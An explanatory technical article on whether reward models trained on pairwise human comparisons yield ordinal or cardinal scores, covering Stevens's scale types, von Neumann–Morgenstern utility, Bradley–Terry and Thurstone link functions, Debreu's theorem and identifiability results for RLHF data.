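# Order and scale in reward models trained on pairwise comparisons

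## What is the difference between an order and a scale, and how does a reward model get its scores?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score for how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train large language models. The language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. When the scores derive from human judgements, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

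Annotators rarely write down scores. Usually, an annotator reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one, and the reward model learns from many such comparisons. Each comparison is ordinal, meaning it records which response is better but not by how much. The scores the model produces appear to show how much better as well. If three responses score 2, 1 and 0, a reader will naturally assume the first exceeds the second by as much as the second exceeds the third, and some optimisation procedures do arithmetic that relies on this assumption. Whether the comparisons justify it depends on what kind of scale the scores form. Psychologists and economists had worked out most of the relevant distinctions by the middle of the twentieth century.

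### Orders, scales and permitted transformations

In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether human sensation can be measured, and its members could not even agree on what measurement is. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that there are several kinds of measurement, which differ in which changes one can make to the numbers while keeping them fit for their purpose.

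An ordinal scale allows any monotone transformation, meaning any that keeps the order. Stevens's example is the hardness of minerals. The numbers show only which minerals are harder, so squaring them all would lose nothing. On a cardinal scale, which Stevens called an interval scale, one can also compare the gaps between numbers. This permits only affine transformations, which multiply every number by the same positive factor and add the same constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, for example, moves the zero and changes the size of a degree, but two equal rises in temperature stay equal. Squaring the readings would make them unequal. Both definitions rest on a rule that *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) illustrates with length. Inches and centimetres are equally legitimate, so one should rely only on statistics that do not depend on the choice between them.

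If three responses to one prompt, A, B and C, have scores of 2, 1 and 0, changing the scores to 1.2, 1 and 0 keeps the same ordinal information but gives a different cardinal scale. The gap between A and B equals the gap between B and C in the first set, but is a fifth of it in the second. No affine transformation turns one set into the other, because affine transformations preserve the ratio of two gaps.

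The difference matters in practice when chance is involved. Suppose someone can either have B for certain or toss a fair coin between A and C, and values the toss at the average of A's and C's scores. The table adds a third set of scores, 7, 5 and 3, made by doubling each score in the first set and adding 3.

| Scores of A, B, C | Gap A to B | Gap B to C | Value of B for certain | Value of an even chance of A or C |
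|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 7, 5, 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.2, 1, 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |

The affine rewriting leaves the two options tied. Under the monotone one, B for certain is better, at 1 against 0.6, although the ranking of the responses is unchanged. A monotone rewriting can just as easily reverse which option is better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) compares an even chance over options with utilities 2 and 4, which averages 3, to an even chance over options with utilities 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the order of all four options, but the second average rises to 5 and now exceeds the first.

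Stevens drew the same lesson for statistics generally. The item in the middle of a ranking stays in the middle under any monotone transformation, so the median can be used on an ordinal scale. An item at the mean is sure to stay there only if the transformation is affine. Stevens warned that averages of ordinal data are in error to the extent that the steps of the scale are unequal, but he did not want to forbid them, since in many cases they had led to fruitful results.

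### How choices between lotteries yield a cardinal scale

If averaging needs a cardinal scale, one way to build it is to ask people about gambles. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed this in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern later gave the idea its standard form. The encyclopedia's example is a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. To find where Bangkok lies between the other two, we offer the traveller a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and vary the chance of Cardiff until the lottery is as attractive as a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up the scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. It scores 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5. Multiplying the first set of scores by 4 and adding 1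 gives the second. The method determines the scores except for a change of this kind, called an affine transformation.

The same question distinguishes the two sets of scores for A, B and C. Someone whose values are 2, 1 and 0 finds B as good as a lottery with a 1/2 chance of A and otherwise C. Someone whose values are 1.2, 1 and 0 needs a 5/6 chance of A to find the lottery as good as B. Comparing only the three responses would not reveal this difference, because both people rank A above B and B above C.

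The construction takes for granted that people value a lottery at the average of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replaced this assumption with four conditions on preferences:

- Completeness: the person can rank any two options, lotteries included.
- Transitivity: someone who ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, ranks A at least as high as C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.
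- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of the same third outcome does not reverse their ranking.

They proved that a person's preferences meet these conditions if and only if the person can be represented as maximising the expected value of some utility function, and that this function is unique up to an affine transformation. The scale can therefore be derived from the person's pattern of choices, without asking them to introspect about how strong their preferences are.

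Real choices do not always fit the pattern. The economist Maurice Allais described a case with a hundred lottery tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket, while the other pays $2,400 on 66 tickets, $2,500 on 33 and nothing on one. Many people take the certain $2,400. The second choice is the same except that those 66 tickets pay nothing under either option, which leaves 34 chances of $2,400 against 33 chances of $2,500. Many people then choose the chance of $2,500. By independence, making the same change to both options should not affect which one a person prefers, and no assignment of utilities to the sums of money makes both choices maximise expected utility.

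Economists have also disputed what a scale built from lotteries measures. *Expected utility* (2002) reports that the statistician Leonard Savage warned against confusing it with the older idea of utility in riskless situations, and that the economist Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". On that view, the numbers can be used to rank gambles but don't measure how much more someone likes one sure thing than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, treats the theorem as a way to measure strength of preference over sure options too.

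Even on the narrower reading, the scale matters for language models, because a language model is itself a kind of lottery. Researchers call the model being trained a policy, and they treat it as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. If one policy answers our prompt with A half the time and C the other half, and another always answers B, choosing between them is like choosing between the coin toss and the certain option, so the order of the three responses does not determine which policy is better.

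### From a comparison to a score

Annotators in RLHF do not usually answer questions about lotteries, so the scale of a reward model must come from somewhere else. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) describes the standard pipeline in three stages: developers fine-tune a language model with supervised learning, train a reward model, and optimise the language model against it.

At the start of the second stage, the fine-tuned model produces two responses to a prompt and an annotator picks one. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, write each record as a prompt, two responses and a label, which is 1 if the annotator prefers the first response and −1 otherwise. The label doesn't record how strong the preference is. They also point out that each response is typically compared only once, so a data set contains about half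 as many comparisons as responses. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for every response. The reward model instead computes its score from the text, so it can apply what it learned from one response to others, including responses no annotator has seen.

The reward model is usually the fine-tuned language model with a linear layer on top that turns its internal representation into one number. It scores each response separately. Only the training objective compares the two responses in a pair, using the difference between their scores, called the score gap.

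To learn from the labels, training needs an assumption about how score gaps produce choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929, with "playing strengths" as its parameters, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ is then

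P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any gap into a number between 0 and 1. Other link functions, such as the normal curve of Thurstone's model, could replace it. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. With scores 2, 1 and 0, A leads B by 1, and σ(1) = 0.731, so the model predicts that annotators choose A over B in about 73 of 100 judgements. The prediction for B over C is the same. A leads C by 2, and σ(2) = 0.881. Each extra point in the gap multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.72, so the odds are 2.72 to 1 for A over B and 7.39 to 1 for A over C.

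The formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding 10 to all three scores changes no prediction. Fang and colleagues therefore describe the scores as identifiable only up to an additive constant. Doubling the scores increases the gap between A and B to 2 and raises the predicted share from 0.731 to 0.881. Within the model, the unit of the scores therefore has a meaning in terms of choice frequencies, the shares of repeated judgements in which one response wins. Bradley–Terry scores are cardinal, with a fixed unit, although every label used to fit them was ordinal.

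Training looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable. If y⁺ is the response the annotator chose and y⁻ the other one, and there are N comparisons, the loss to minimise is

L(r) = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

The loss from one comparison is 0.693 when the two scores are equal. It falls to 0.313 if the chosen response leads by 1 and to 0.127 if it leads by 2, but rises to 1.313 if the chosen response trails by 1. The slope of the loss determines how strongly the comparison raises the chosen response's score relative to the other. Its size equals the probability that the model gave to the opposite label, which is 0.5 for equal scores, 0.269 for a lead of 1 and 0.731 when the chosen response trails by 1. Comparisons that the model already predicts well therefore have little further effect on it.

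When labels disagree, the gap between two scores settles at a finite size. Suppose 1,000 annotators judged B against C and 731 of them chose B. In training, the 731 labels for B widen the gap and the 269 labels for C narrow it. These effects balance when σ of the gap equals 0.731, which happens at a gap of 1. Usually each pair has only one label, so the network has to infer such frequencies from the labels on other, similar pairs.

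Developers often normalise the finished scores to keep the next stage stable, commonly by subtracting an average and dividing by a measure of spread. This affine transformation preserves the order of the responses and the ratios between gaps, but not the scores' fixed unit.

### Optimising against the score

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) summarizes RLHF as fitting a reward to ordinal labels, then choosing the policy with the highest mean reward. Stevens held that taking a mean requires more than rank order. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the numbers to be averaged.

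In practice developers do not let the policy chase the mean without restraint. The KL-regularised objective is to find the policy π that maximises

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the first term is the expected score of the policy's own responses, π₀ is the reference policy (the model before training on rewards), KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, and β sets the price of departing. This objective has a known exact solution, which *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives in one line, though for large models developers approach it step by step with a reinforcement learning algorithm. A simpler way to use a reward model leaves the policy untouched: best-of-n sampling draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score.

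Reward models trained on comparisons are now one source of reward among others. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes using automatic rules and test cases to reward tasks that are easy to check. For other tasks, the developers replaced the traditional scalar reward model with a language model that judges responses by rubrics, which are lists of written criteria. Rubric-based rewards can still depend on comparisons. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), for example, uses pairwise preferences to train both the model that writes the rubric and the model that scores responses against it.

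## What information do pairwise comparisons contain before a model is fitted?

A Bradley–Terry model gives every response a score, however few comparisons it was fitted to. To find out how much of a score was already in the data, we have to look at the comparisons before assuming any formula that links them to scores. The information they contain depends mostly on how often each pair is judged. A single judgement puts two responses in order, while repeated judgements show how often one is chosen over the other. These frequencies, collected for many pairs, can also put the gaps between scores in order, and under conditions that economists worked out in the 1950s, that ordering is enough for a cardinal scale.

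### One judgement per pair

Suppose one annotator picks A over B, and another picks B over C. If preference is transitive, A also ranks above C, which gives the order of all three. Any scores in that order fit both labels, including (2, 1, 0), (1.2, 1, 0) and (100, 1, 0). If the annotators had instead picked A over B and A over C, the labels would leave B and C unordered. Single judgements therefore yield a partial order, which can leave some pairs unranked.

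Annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons connects an answer to a tax question with a poem. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to the tax question would not change which response scores higher in any compared pair. As Fang and colleagues note, a global ranking requires a connected comparison graph, in which a chain of comparisons links any two items. When comparisons stay within prompts, the graph has at least one separate piece per prompt, and a different constant can be added to the scores in each piece without contradicting the labels.

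Even the order within a pair is uncertain if people disagree. When 73% of judgements favour A over B, a single label has a 27% chance of ranking B above A.

### Repeated judgements and choice frequencies

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe the content of comparison data without assuming that scores exist. They treat a data set as a sample from a distribution P over triplets, each made up of a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. From P they define the conditional preference distribution:

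ω(y preferred to y′, given x) = P(x, y, y′) / (P(x, y, y′) + P(x, y′, y)).

Here P(x, y, y′) is the probability that a triplet has prompt x, winner y and loser y′. The denominator adds the probability of the opposite result, P(x, y′, y). The ratio is a choice frequency, the share of comparisons between y and y′ on prompt x that y won.

Suppose a data set holds 1,000 comparisons of A with B, of which A won 731, and 2,000 comparisons of B with C, of which B won 1,462. The conditional preference distribution is 0.731 for both pairs, even though annotators compared B with C twice as often. Pukdee and colleagues record how often each pair was compared, regardless of which item won, in a separate comparison distribution. A and C were never compared, so dividing wins by comparisons gives 0/0, and any value for that pair has to come from an assumption.

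The frequencies in a conditional preference distribution need not fit any set of scores. For example, A could beat B, B beat C and C beat A, each in 60% of judgements. Fang and colleagues note that n items have n(n − 1)/2 pair frequencies, but a model that gives each item one score has only n − 1 free parameters. For ten responses, that is 45 frequencies and 9 parameters. When no scores reproduce the frequencies, Bradley–Terry training finds the scores whose predicted frequencies are closest.

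A choice frequency also doesn't show where the disagreement came from. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry formula by assuming that each annotator judges consistently but has a personal bias, so the randomness comes from which annotator gets the pair. They add that the same formula follows if the randomness is in the act of comparison. A frequency of 0.731 might mean that 73% of people always choose A, or that everyone chooses A 73% of the time. The triplets don't record who made each judgement, so both cases produce the same distribution.

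The closer a frequency is to 50%, the more judgements it takes to find the order. With scores of 2, 1 and 0, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats B in 73% of judgements, and the majority among 101 annotators would almost never favour B. With scores of 1.2, 1 and 0, the share falls to 55%, and the majority would favour B about 16% of the time. Pukdee and colleagues observed the same effect in a simulation with 16 items. They generated comparisons from two sets of scores that had the same order, only one of which was evenly spaced, and trained a small network on each set of comparisons. The network recovered the order more accurately from the evenly spaced scores, but this advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

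### From frequencies to an ordering of gaps

In the first half of the twentieth century, most economists came to hold that choices reveal only an order. Baccelli and Mongin (2016), in *Choice-based cardinal utility*, trace this view, and quote the economist R. G. D. Allen, who wrote in 1935 that no act of choice could express the intensity of a preference. Only introspection, or asking people, could support claims about it. The argument is sound for single choices. Frequencies offer a way round it, if one assumes that a larger gap makes for a more lopsided vote. Write p(w, x) for the frequency with which people choose w over x. The assumption is that some utility function u satisfies

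p(w, x) ≥ p(y, z) if and only if u(w) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

Ryan (2015), in *Binary Choice Probabilities on Mixture Sets*, uses the term "strong utility representation" when the choice probability is a strictly increasing function of the utility difference. The function may be logistic, as in Bradley–Terry, or cumulative normal, as in Thurstone's model, or it may have another, unspecified shape.

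Even this loose assumption distinguishes the two sets of scores for A, B and C. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0, A must beat B exactly as often as B beats C. If they are 1.2, 1 and 0, A must beat B less often than B beats C. But we couldn't recover the 1.2 from that result, because scores of 1.9, 1 and 0 also make the gap between A and B the smaller one. With three responses, we can learn which gap is larger, but not the ratio between them.

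Comparisons with more responses can determine the ratio of the gaps. Suppose four other responses rank between C and B, and each of the six responses above C beats the one immediately below it in 55% of judgements. Equal frequencies mean equal gaps, so there are five equal steps from C to B and one from B to A. The gap between B and C is therefore five times the gap between A and B, as it is when A, B and C have scores of 1.2, 1 and 0. This conclusion doesn't require a formula for turning gaps into frequencies.

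The economist Gérard Debreu turned this idea into a theorem in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958). It has three conditions:

- Completeness: p(w, x) + p(x, w) = 1, so every judgement ends in a choice.
- The quadruple condition: if p(w, x) ≤ p(y, z), then p(w, y) ≤ p(x, z).
- Solvability: if one option beats x less often than some frequency q, and another beats x more often than q, then a further option beats x with frequency exactly q.

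If all three conditions hold, there is a utility function whose differences have the same order as the frequencies, and this function is unique up to an affine transformation. The frequencies then determine a cardinal scale, though not its unit.

The quadruple condition follows from rearranging an inequality. If u(w) − u(x) is at most u(y) − u(z), then u(w) − u(y) is at most u(x) − u(z). Frequencies that depend only on utility differences must satisfy the same rule, and we can check this without knowing any utilities.

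People's judgements may well violate the quadruple condition, which implies that two responses that do equally well against a third must tie with each other. Suppose people compare an essay, a copy of it with one spelling mistake, and a quite different essay on the same subject. They may choose the clean version over the copy 99% of the time, since nothing else distinguishes them, yet split evenly when either version is compared with the different essay. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) makes the general point that the models Debreu and others characterised ignore how much the options differ in kind. These models also impose strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if w beats x and x beats y, each in at least half of judgements, then w beats y at least as often as w beats x and at least as often as x beats y. The essays break this rule too, because the clean version beats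 the copy 99% of the time and the copy ties with the different essay, but the clean version beats the different essay only half the time.

Solvability guarantees intermediate responses, so one can divide any gap into arbitrarily small equal steps. It requires a response for each of infinitely many frequencies, so no finite set of responses satisfies it unless every pair ties. Real data can therefore only approach the theorem's result. Each further response adds inequalities between gaps and narrows the range of scores that fit.

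Debreu's scale is unique up to an affine transformation only among functions whose *differences* match the frequencies, and the frequencies alone don't determine whether to use differences or ratios. Fang and colleagues present the Bradley–Terry model in a second form, in which each item has a positive strength and wins with probability equal to its own strength divided by the sum of the two. The strengths are the exponentials of the scores, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become strengths of 7.39, 2.72 and 1. Both forms predict the same frequencies, but the scores are equally spaced and the strengths have gaps of 4.67 and 1.72. Baccelli and Mongin call a utility function relatively cardinal when it is unique up to an affine transformation only within a chosen form of representation. It is a separate question whether the differences also measure how strongly anyone prefers one response to another.

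### Why noisy judgements can reveal more than perfect ones

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) study how much of a reward function could be recovered from unlimited comparisons. An agent receives a reward at each step, and a judge compares whole series of steps, or parts of them, by total reward, with later rewards discounted. The judge is either noiseless and always picks the higher total, or noisy and picks according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which they call Boltzmann noise. For each kind of judge, they work out which changes to the rewards would leave all the comparisons unchanged.

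The noisy judge's comparisons contain more information about the rewards than the noiseless judge's. When the noisy judge compares complete series from the starting point, the comparisons determine the total rewards up to a constant that is the same for every series. If the judge also compares fragments, down to a single step against no step at all, the comparisons determine the reward of every possible step exactly. With the noiseless judge, multiplying all rewards by a positive number never changes a comparison. In some environments, the comparisons also stay the same under any monotone transformation of the rewards that keeps zero at zero.

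In environments where rewards are added across steps, comparing totals can reveal something about the gaps between rewards. If a noiseless judge prefers one step to two others combined, that step's reward must exceed their sum, which tells us more than the order of the three. When a response receives a single score as a whole, there are no such sums to compare, so noiseless judgements of A, B and C would reveal only their order. A noiseless judge picks A over B every time, whether the scores of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0 or 1.2, 1 and 0. A Bradley–Terry judge, whose choice probabilities depend on the gap between scores, picks A over B 73% of the time with the first set of scores and 55% with the second.

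A judge's errors show how far apart two responses are only if the error rate depends on that gap. If a judge mistakenly picks the worse response one time in ten whatever the gap, every frequency will be 0.9 or 0.1, except for ties, and unlimited data will again give only an order. Skalse and colleagues say their result relies heavily on the exact structure of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise do not reveal cardinal information. The result also relies on infinite data, with every pair compared repeatedly. Skalse and colleagues think real data are unlikely to follow the assumed process perfectly.

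Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem implies that preferences between lotteries over series of steps determine the total rewards of those series up to a positive affine transformation. The noisy judge's choices also fix the unit of reward, but only because the analysis assumes that we know how noisy the judge is.

### How much repetition real data sets contain

Sun and colleagues compare two uses of the Bradley–Terry model. One is the chatbot arena, where people vote between answers from two language models and each language model gets a score. An arena with 130 models collected more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. If the votes were spread evenly over the 8,385 possible pairs, each pair would get about 200, enough to estimate a choice frequency with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. An arena of this size can therefore measure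 choice frequencies directly and rank many of the gaps between models by size, except those too similar to distinguish.

Reward-modelling data falls far short of this because each response is usually compared only once. Sun and colleagues cite a theoretical lower bound on the number of random comparisons needed to estimate N separate scores. The bound grows in proportion to N log N, as does the number of comparisons needed to sort N items. For 100,000 responses, N log N is about 1.15 million, but comparing each response once gives only 50,000 comparisons. No two of these comparisons would share a response, so they would not connect one pair to another, even when the prompt is the same.

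When each pair is labelled only once, the data give an unreliable order within the pair, and the share of judgements that favour a response is always 0 or 1. If each response's score could be set independently, training would widen the gap between the two scores without limit, because the loss from a single label keeps falling towards zero as the gap grows. Stopping early or penalising large scores would halt the growth, but the developer's settings would then determine the size of the gap. The reward model has to combine evidence from different pairs for annotators' disagreements to determine it.

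### How a network pools similar pairs

A reward model can combine evidence because it computes scores from the text. The simplest version describes each response by a list of numerical features φ(x, y) and takes a weighted sum of them, r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y). The score gap is then

r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = w · (φ(x, y) − φ(x, y′)).

When the score is a weighted sum of features, two pairs whose features differ in the same way must receive the same score gap, whatever their labels were. Sun and colleagues trace this version to work from 1973 and note that it is equivalent to ordinary logistic regression on the differences between features. Sports analysts use the same approach to predict results for a team that has not yet played, based on facts such as its line-up and funding. Reward models usually replace the weighted sum with a neural network, which also shares information between similar pairs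 but can more easily give them different gaps.

Suppose 1,000 different questions each have a direct answer and a rambling one. One annotator judges each pair, and in 731 cases the annotator picks the direct answer. If the model's features are the same for all 1,000 pairs, training gives each pair a reward gap of 1 between the two answers, which corresponds to choosing the direct answer 73.1% of the time. Because each pair has only one judgment, this frequency describes the whole collection and need not hold for any particular pair.

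Suppose half of the questions are urgent medical questions, where 450 of 500 annotators chose the direct answer, and the rest are casual, where 281 of 500 did. A network that separates the two kinds gives the medical pairs a score gap of 2.20 and the casual pairs a gap of 0.25. The labels are the same 1,000 as before, and the direct answer still ranks first in every pair, but the gaps, which had all been equal, now differ by a factor of almost nine. The cardinal part of the scores therefore depends on which pairs the network treats as similar, which the annotators did not decide.

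Pooling distorts the order of the answers less easily than the scale, but it can still get the order wrong. If the direct answer had won 490 of 500 comparisons on medical questions and 241 of 500 on casual ones, its total would again be 731. The pooled data would then rank the direct answer first on casual questions too, although a slight majority preferred the rambling one there.

Sun and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, pooling comparisons across different pairs lets a neural network's predicted choice probabilities approach the true ones as the number of comparisons grows, even if no pair is repeated. They assume that the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding, the list of numbers that represents a prompt and response, so responses with similar embeddings must have similar rewards. They also assume that annotators choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula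 and that training comes close to the best possible fit. The guaranteed bound on the prediction error shrinks more slowly with data when the embedding has more dimensions.

Pukdee and colleagues measure whether the comparisons can determine the scores for a given kind of model. For any two score functions the model could represent, they take the average squared difference between the gaps the functions assign to the compared pairs, and divide it by how much the difference between the functions varies across test responses. The connectivity is the smallest such ratio. If two functions assign the same gaps to every compared pair but different gaps to test responses, the connectivity is zero, and no number of labels on those pairs could distinguish the functions. When every response has its own free score, connectivity reduces to a standard measure of how well a graph is connected, which is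 zero if the graph has separate pieces. A model with shared features can still have positive connectivity on the same comparisons.

They also computed a version of the measure for four public preference data sets. For each data set, they trained a linear scoring layer on 10,000 pairs, using fixed embeddings from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four layers on pairs from one of the data sets, UltraFeedback, with new labels from another reward model.

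| Training data | Average learned gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Test pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

Pukdee and colleagues attribute the low connectivity and accuracy of HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF to a mismatch with the test set, because those two data sets concentrate on safety while UltraFeedback covers more general instructions. Connectivity is only loosely related to accuracy. SHP has the highest connectivity but not the highest accuracy, and PKU-SafeRLHF slightly outperforms HH-RLHF with about a quarter of its connectivity. Four data sets and one test set are also little to generalise from. The test counts only how many pairs each model puts in the right order, so a model could do well on it even if the gaps between its rewards bore no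 relation to how often people would choose one response over the other.

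## What does the Bradley–Terry assumption add to the comparisons?

If annotators choose A over B in 75% of judgements, Bradley–Terry training gives A a lead of 1.10, while Thurstone's model, fitted to the same judgements, gives a lead of 0.67. Each model adds to the comparisons a link function, which determines how the scores are spaced, and an assumption about how noisy people's judgements are, which determines the scores' unit. The zero point for each prompt remains arbitrary. Data can contradict a link function only if annotators have judged overlapping pairs many times, which is rare in reward-modelling data.

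### How noise produces a link function

Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, describe a family of models that includes both Bradley–Terry and Thurstone. Every response has a fixed utility u. In each judgement, random noise X shifts how good each response appears, and the annotator picks the one that appears better. The noise terms are independent draws from a single distribution. A therefore beats B when u(A) + X(A) exceeds u(B) + X(B), or equivalently when X(B) − X(A) is smaller than the gap d = u(A) − u(B). This gives

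P(A preferred to B) = F(d), where F(d) is the probability that X(B) − X(A) is less than d.

The link function F is thus the cumulative distribution of the difference between two noise terms, so choosing the noise also chooses the link.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone chose normal noise in 1927. The difference between two independent normal variables with variance s² is normal, with variance 2s². If s² is 1/2, the link is the standard cumulative normal curve, Φ(d).

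Bradley–Terry follows from Gumbel noise, a skewed distribution that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. A Gumbel variable falls below t with probability exp(−e^(−t)), and its density at t is e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)). Suppose A's noise is t. Then A wins if B's noise is below t + d, which has probability exp(−e^(−t) e^(−d)). Averaging over all values of t gives

F(d) = ∫ exp(−e^(−t) e^(−d)) · e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t)) dt = ∫ e^(−t) exp(−e^(−t) (1 + e^(−d))) dt.

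Substituting z = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−z(1 + e^(−d))) over z from zero to infinity, which equals 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), the logistic function σ(d).

Neither choice of distribution was based on direct observation of the noise. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, quotes Thurstone's suggestion that researchers try triangular and other distributions and see which leaves the smallest errors. A good fit to the logistic curve would not show that the noise is Gumbel. Yellott shows that some other noise distributions also have logistic differences, so pairwise choices can't distinguish them from the Gumbel. Choices from sets of three could, because with three options only Gumbel noise keeps the odds between two options independent of what else is on offer.

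There is also an argument for Gumbel noise from first principles. Yellott imagines someone choosing between coffee, tea and milk, and then between k identical cups of each. It seems reasonable that the chance of choosing coffee should stay the same. With Gumbel noise it does, because the largest of k Gumbel variables is also a Gumbel variable, shifted up by log k, and all three drinks get the same shift. Yellott proves that no other noise in this family has this property. However, the argument requires each identical cup to have its own independent noise, which is hard to believe when nobody can tell the cups apart. Fang and colleagues report a different justification. Among models that match a given average number of wins for each item, Bradley–Terry has the greatest total entropy, meaning it leaves the outcomes as uncertain as those averages allow. This makes it a natural default, but it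 can still be wrong about a particular group of annotators.

### Spacing

To see how the link affects the scores, we can take the score gap for a 75% choice frequency as one step and measure the gaps for other frequencies in these steps. The table also includes a third link from the literature, which follows from exponential noise. The difference between two noise terms then has a Laplace distribution, and F(d) = 1 − e^(−d)/2 for positive gaps.

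| Choice frequency | Normal link (Thurstone) | Logistic link (Bradley–Terry) | Laplace link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 75% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 99% | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| 99.9% | 4.6 | 6.3 | 9.0 |

For the logistic link, the gap is the logarithm of the odds, so the entry for 99% is log 99 / log 3, or 4.595 / 1.099. For the normal link, it is 2.326 / 0.674. The links nearly agree up to about 90% and diverge above that, because they differ most in how often extreme noise occurs. Large noise differences are very rare under the normal distribution, so a moderate gap is enough to produce near-unanimous choices. They are more common under the Laplace distribution, so the same near-unanimity requires a wider gap.

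The choice of link function can change which policy has the higher average score. Suppose A beats B in 99% of judgements and B beats C in 75%. If C scores 0 and B scores 1, these frequencies give A a score of 5.2 with a logistic link and 4.4 with a normal link, so the order of the three responses is the same with both. A policy that answers A 21% of the time and C otherwise averages 1.09 with the logistic link, which is better than always answering B, but 0.93 with the normal link, which is worse.

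### Unit and zero point

The scale of the noise sets the unit of utility. If Gumbel noise has scale b instead of 1, the probability that A beats B becomes σ(d/b). Doubling both the utilities and the noise doesn't change how often A beats B, so the comparisons only determine utility divided by the noise scale. As Sun and colleagues note, one can absorb the noise scale into the utilities, and ordinary Bradley–Terry training does this by setting b to 1.

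Suppose one group of annotators has utilities of 2, 1 and 0 for our three responses and noise of scale 1. A more distracted group has the same utilities but noise of scale 2. The distracted group chooses A over B in 62% of judgements instead of 73%, and a model trained on its labels learns scores of 1, 0.5 and 0. Each point in these scores represents twice as large a difference in utility as a point in scores learned from the first group. Sun and colleagues assume the same noise distribution for every prompt and response when they derive the formula. If annotators are more erratic about poems than about arithmetic, this assumption fails, and a point on a poem represents a larger difference in utility than a point on an arithmetic problem.

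The Bradley–Terry assumption does not fix a zero point, since we can add a different constant to each prompt's scores without changing any prediction. Statisticians usually choose a zero by convention, such as making the scores sum to zero or setting one item's score to zero. A neural network's scores have some average level for each prompt, but the Bradley–Terry loss would be the same at any other level. A tax answer that scores 8 might therefore be poor for its prompt, while a poem that scores −3 is excellent for its own.

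*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) makes the related criticism that developers can't easily set a score threshold they trust for accepting responses. It proposes a reward model that predicts a probability for each of a fixed set of ratings, and training can use extra labels that mark responses as good, normal or bad. Those labels give the ratings a fixed meaning that comparisons alone would not.

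### Testing the link

A link function restricts how the frequencies for different pairs fit together. Under Bradley–Terry, gaps add, so odds multiply:

odds of A over C = (odds of A over B) × (odds of B over C).

If A beats B and B beats C in 75% of judgements each, both odds are 3 to 1. The Bradley–Terry model multiplies them, so the odds of A over C must be 9 to 1, or 90%. Thurstone's model adds two gaps of 0.674 and predicts Φ(1.349), or 91.1%. The Laplace link predicts 87.5%. Yellott notes that the psychologist Duncan Luce published a table in 1959 showing how closely the logistic and normal predictions agree.

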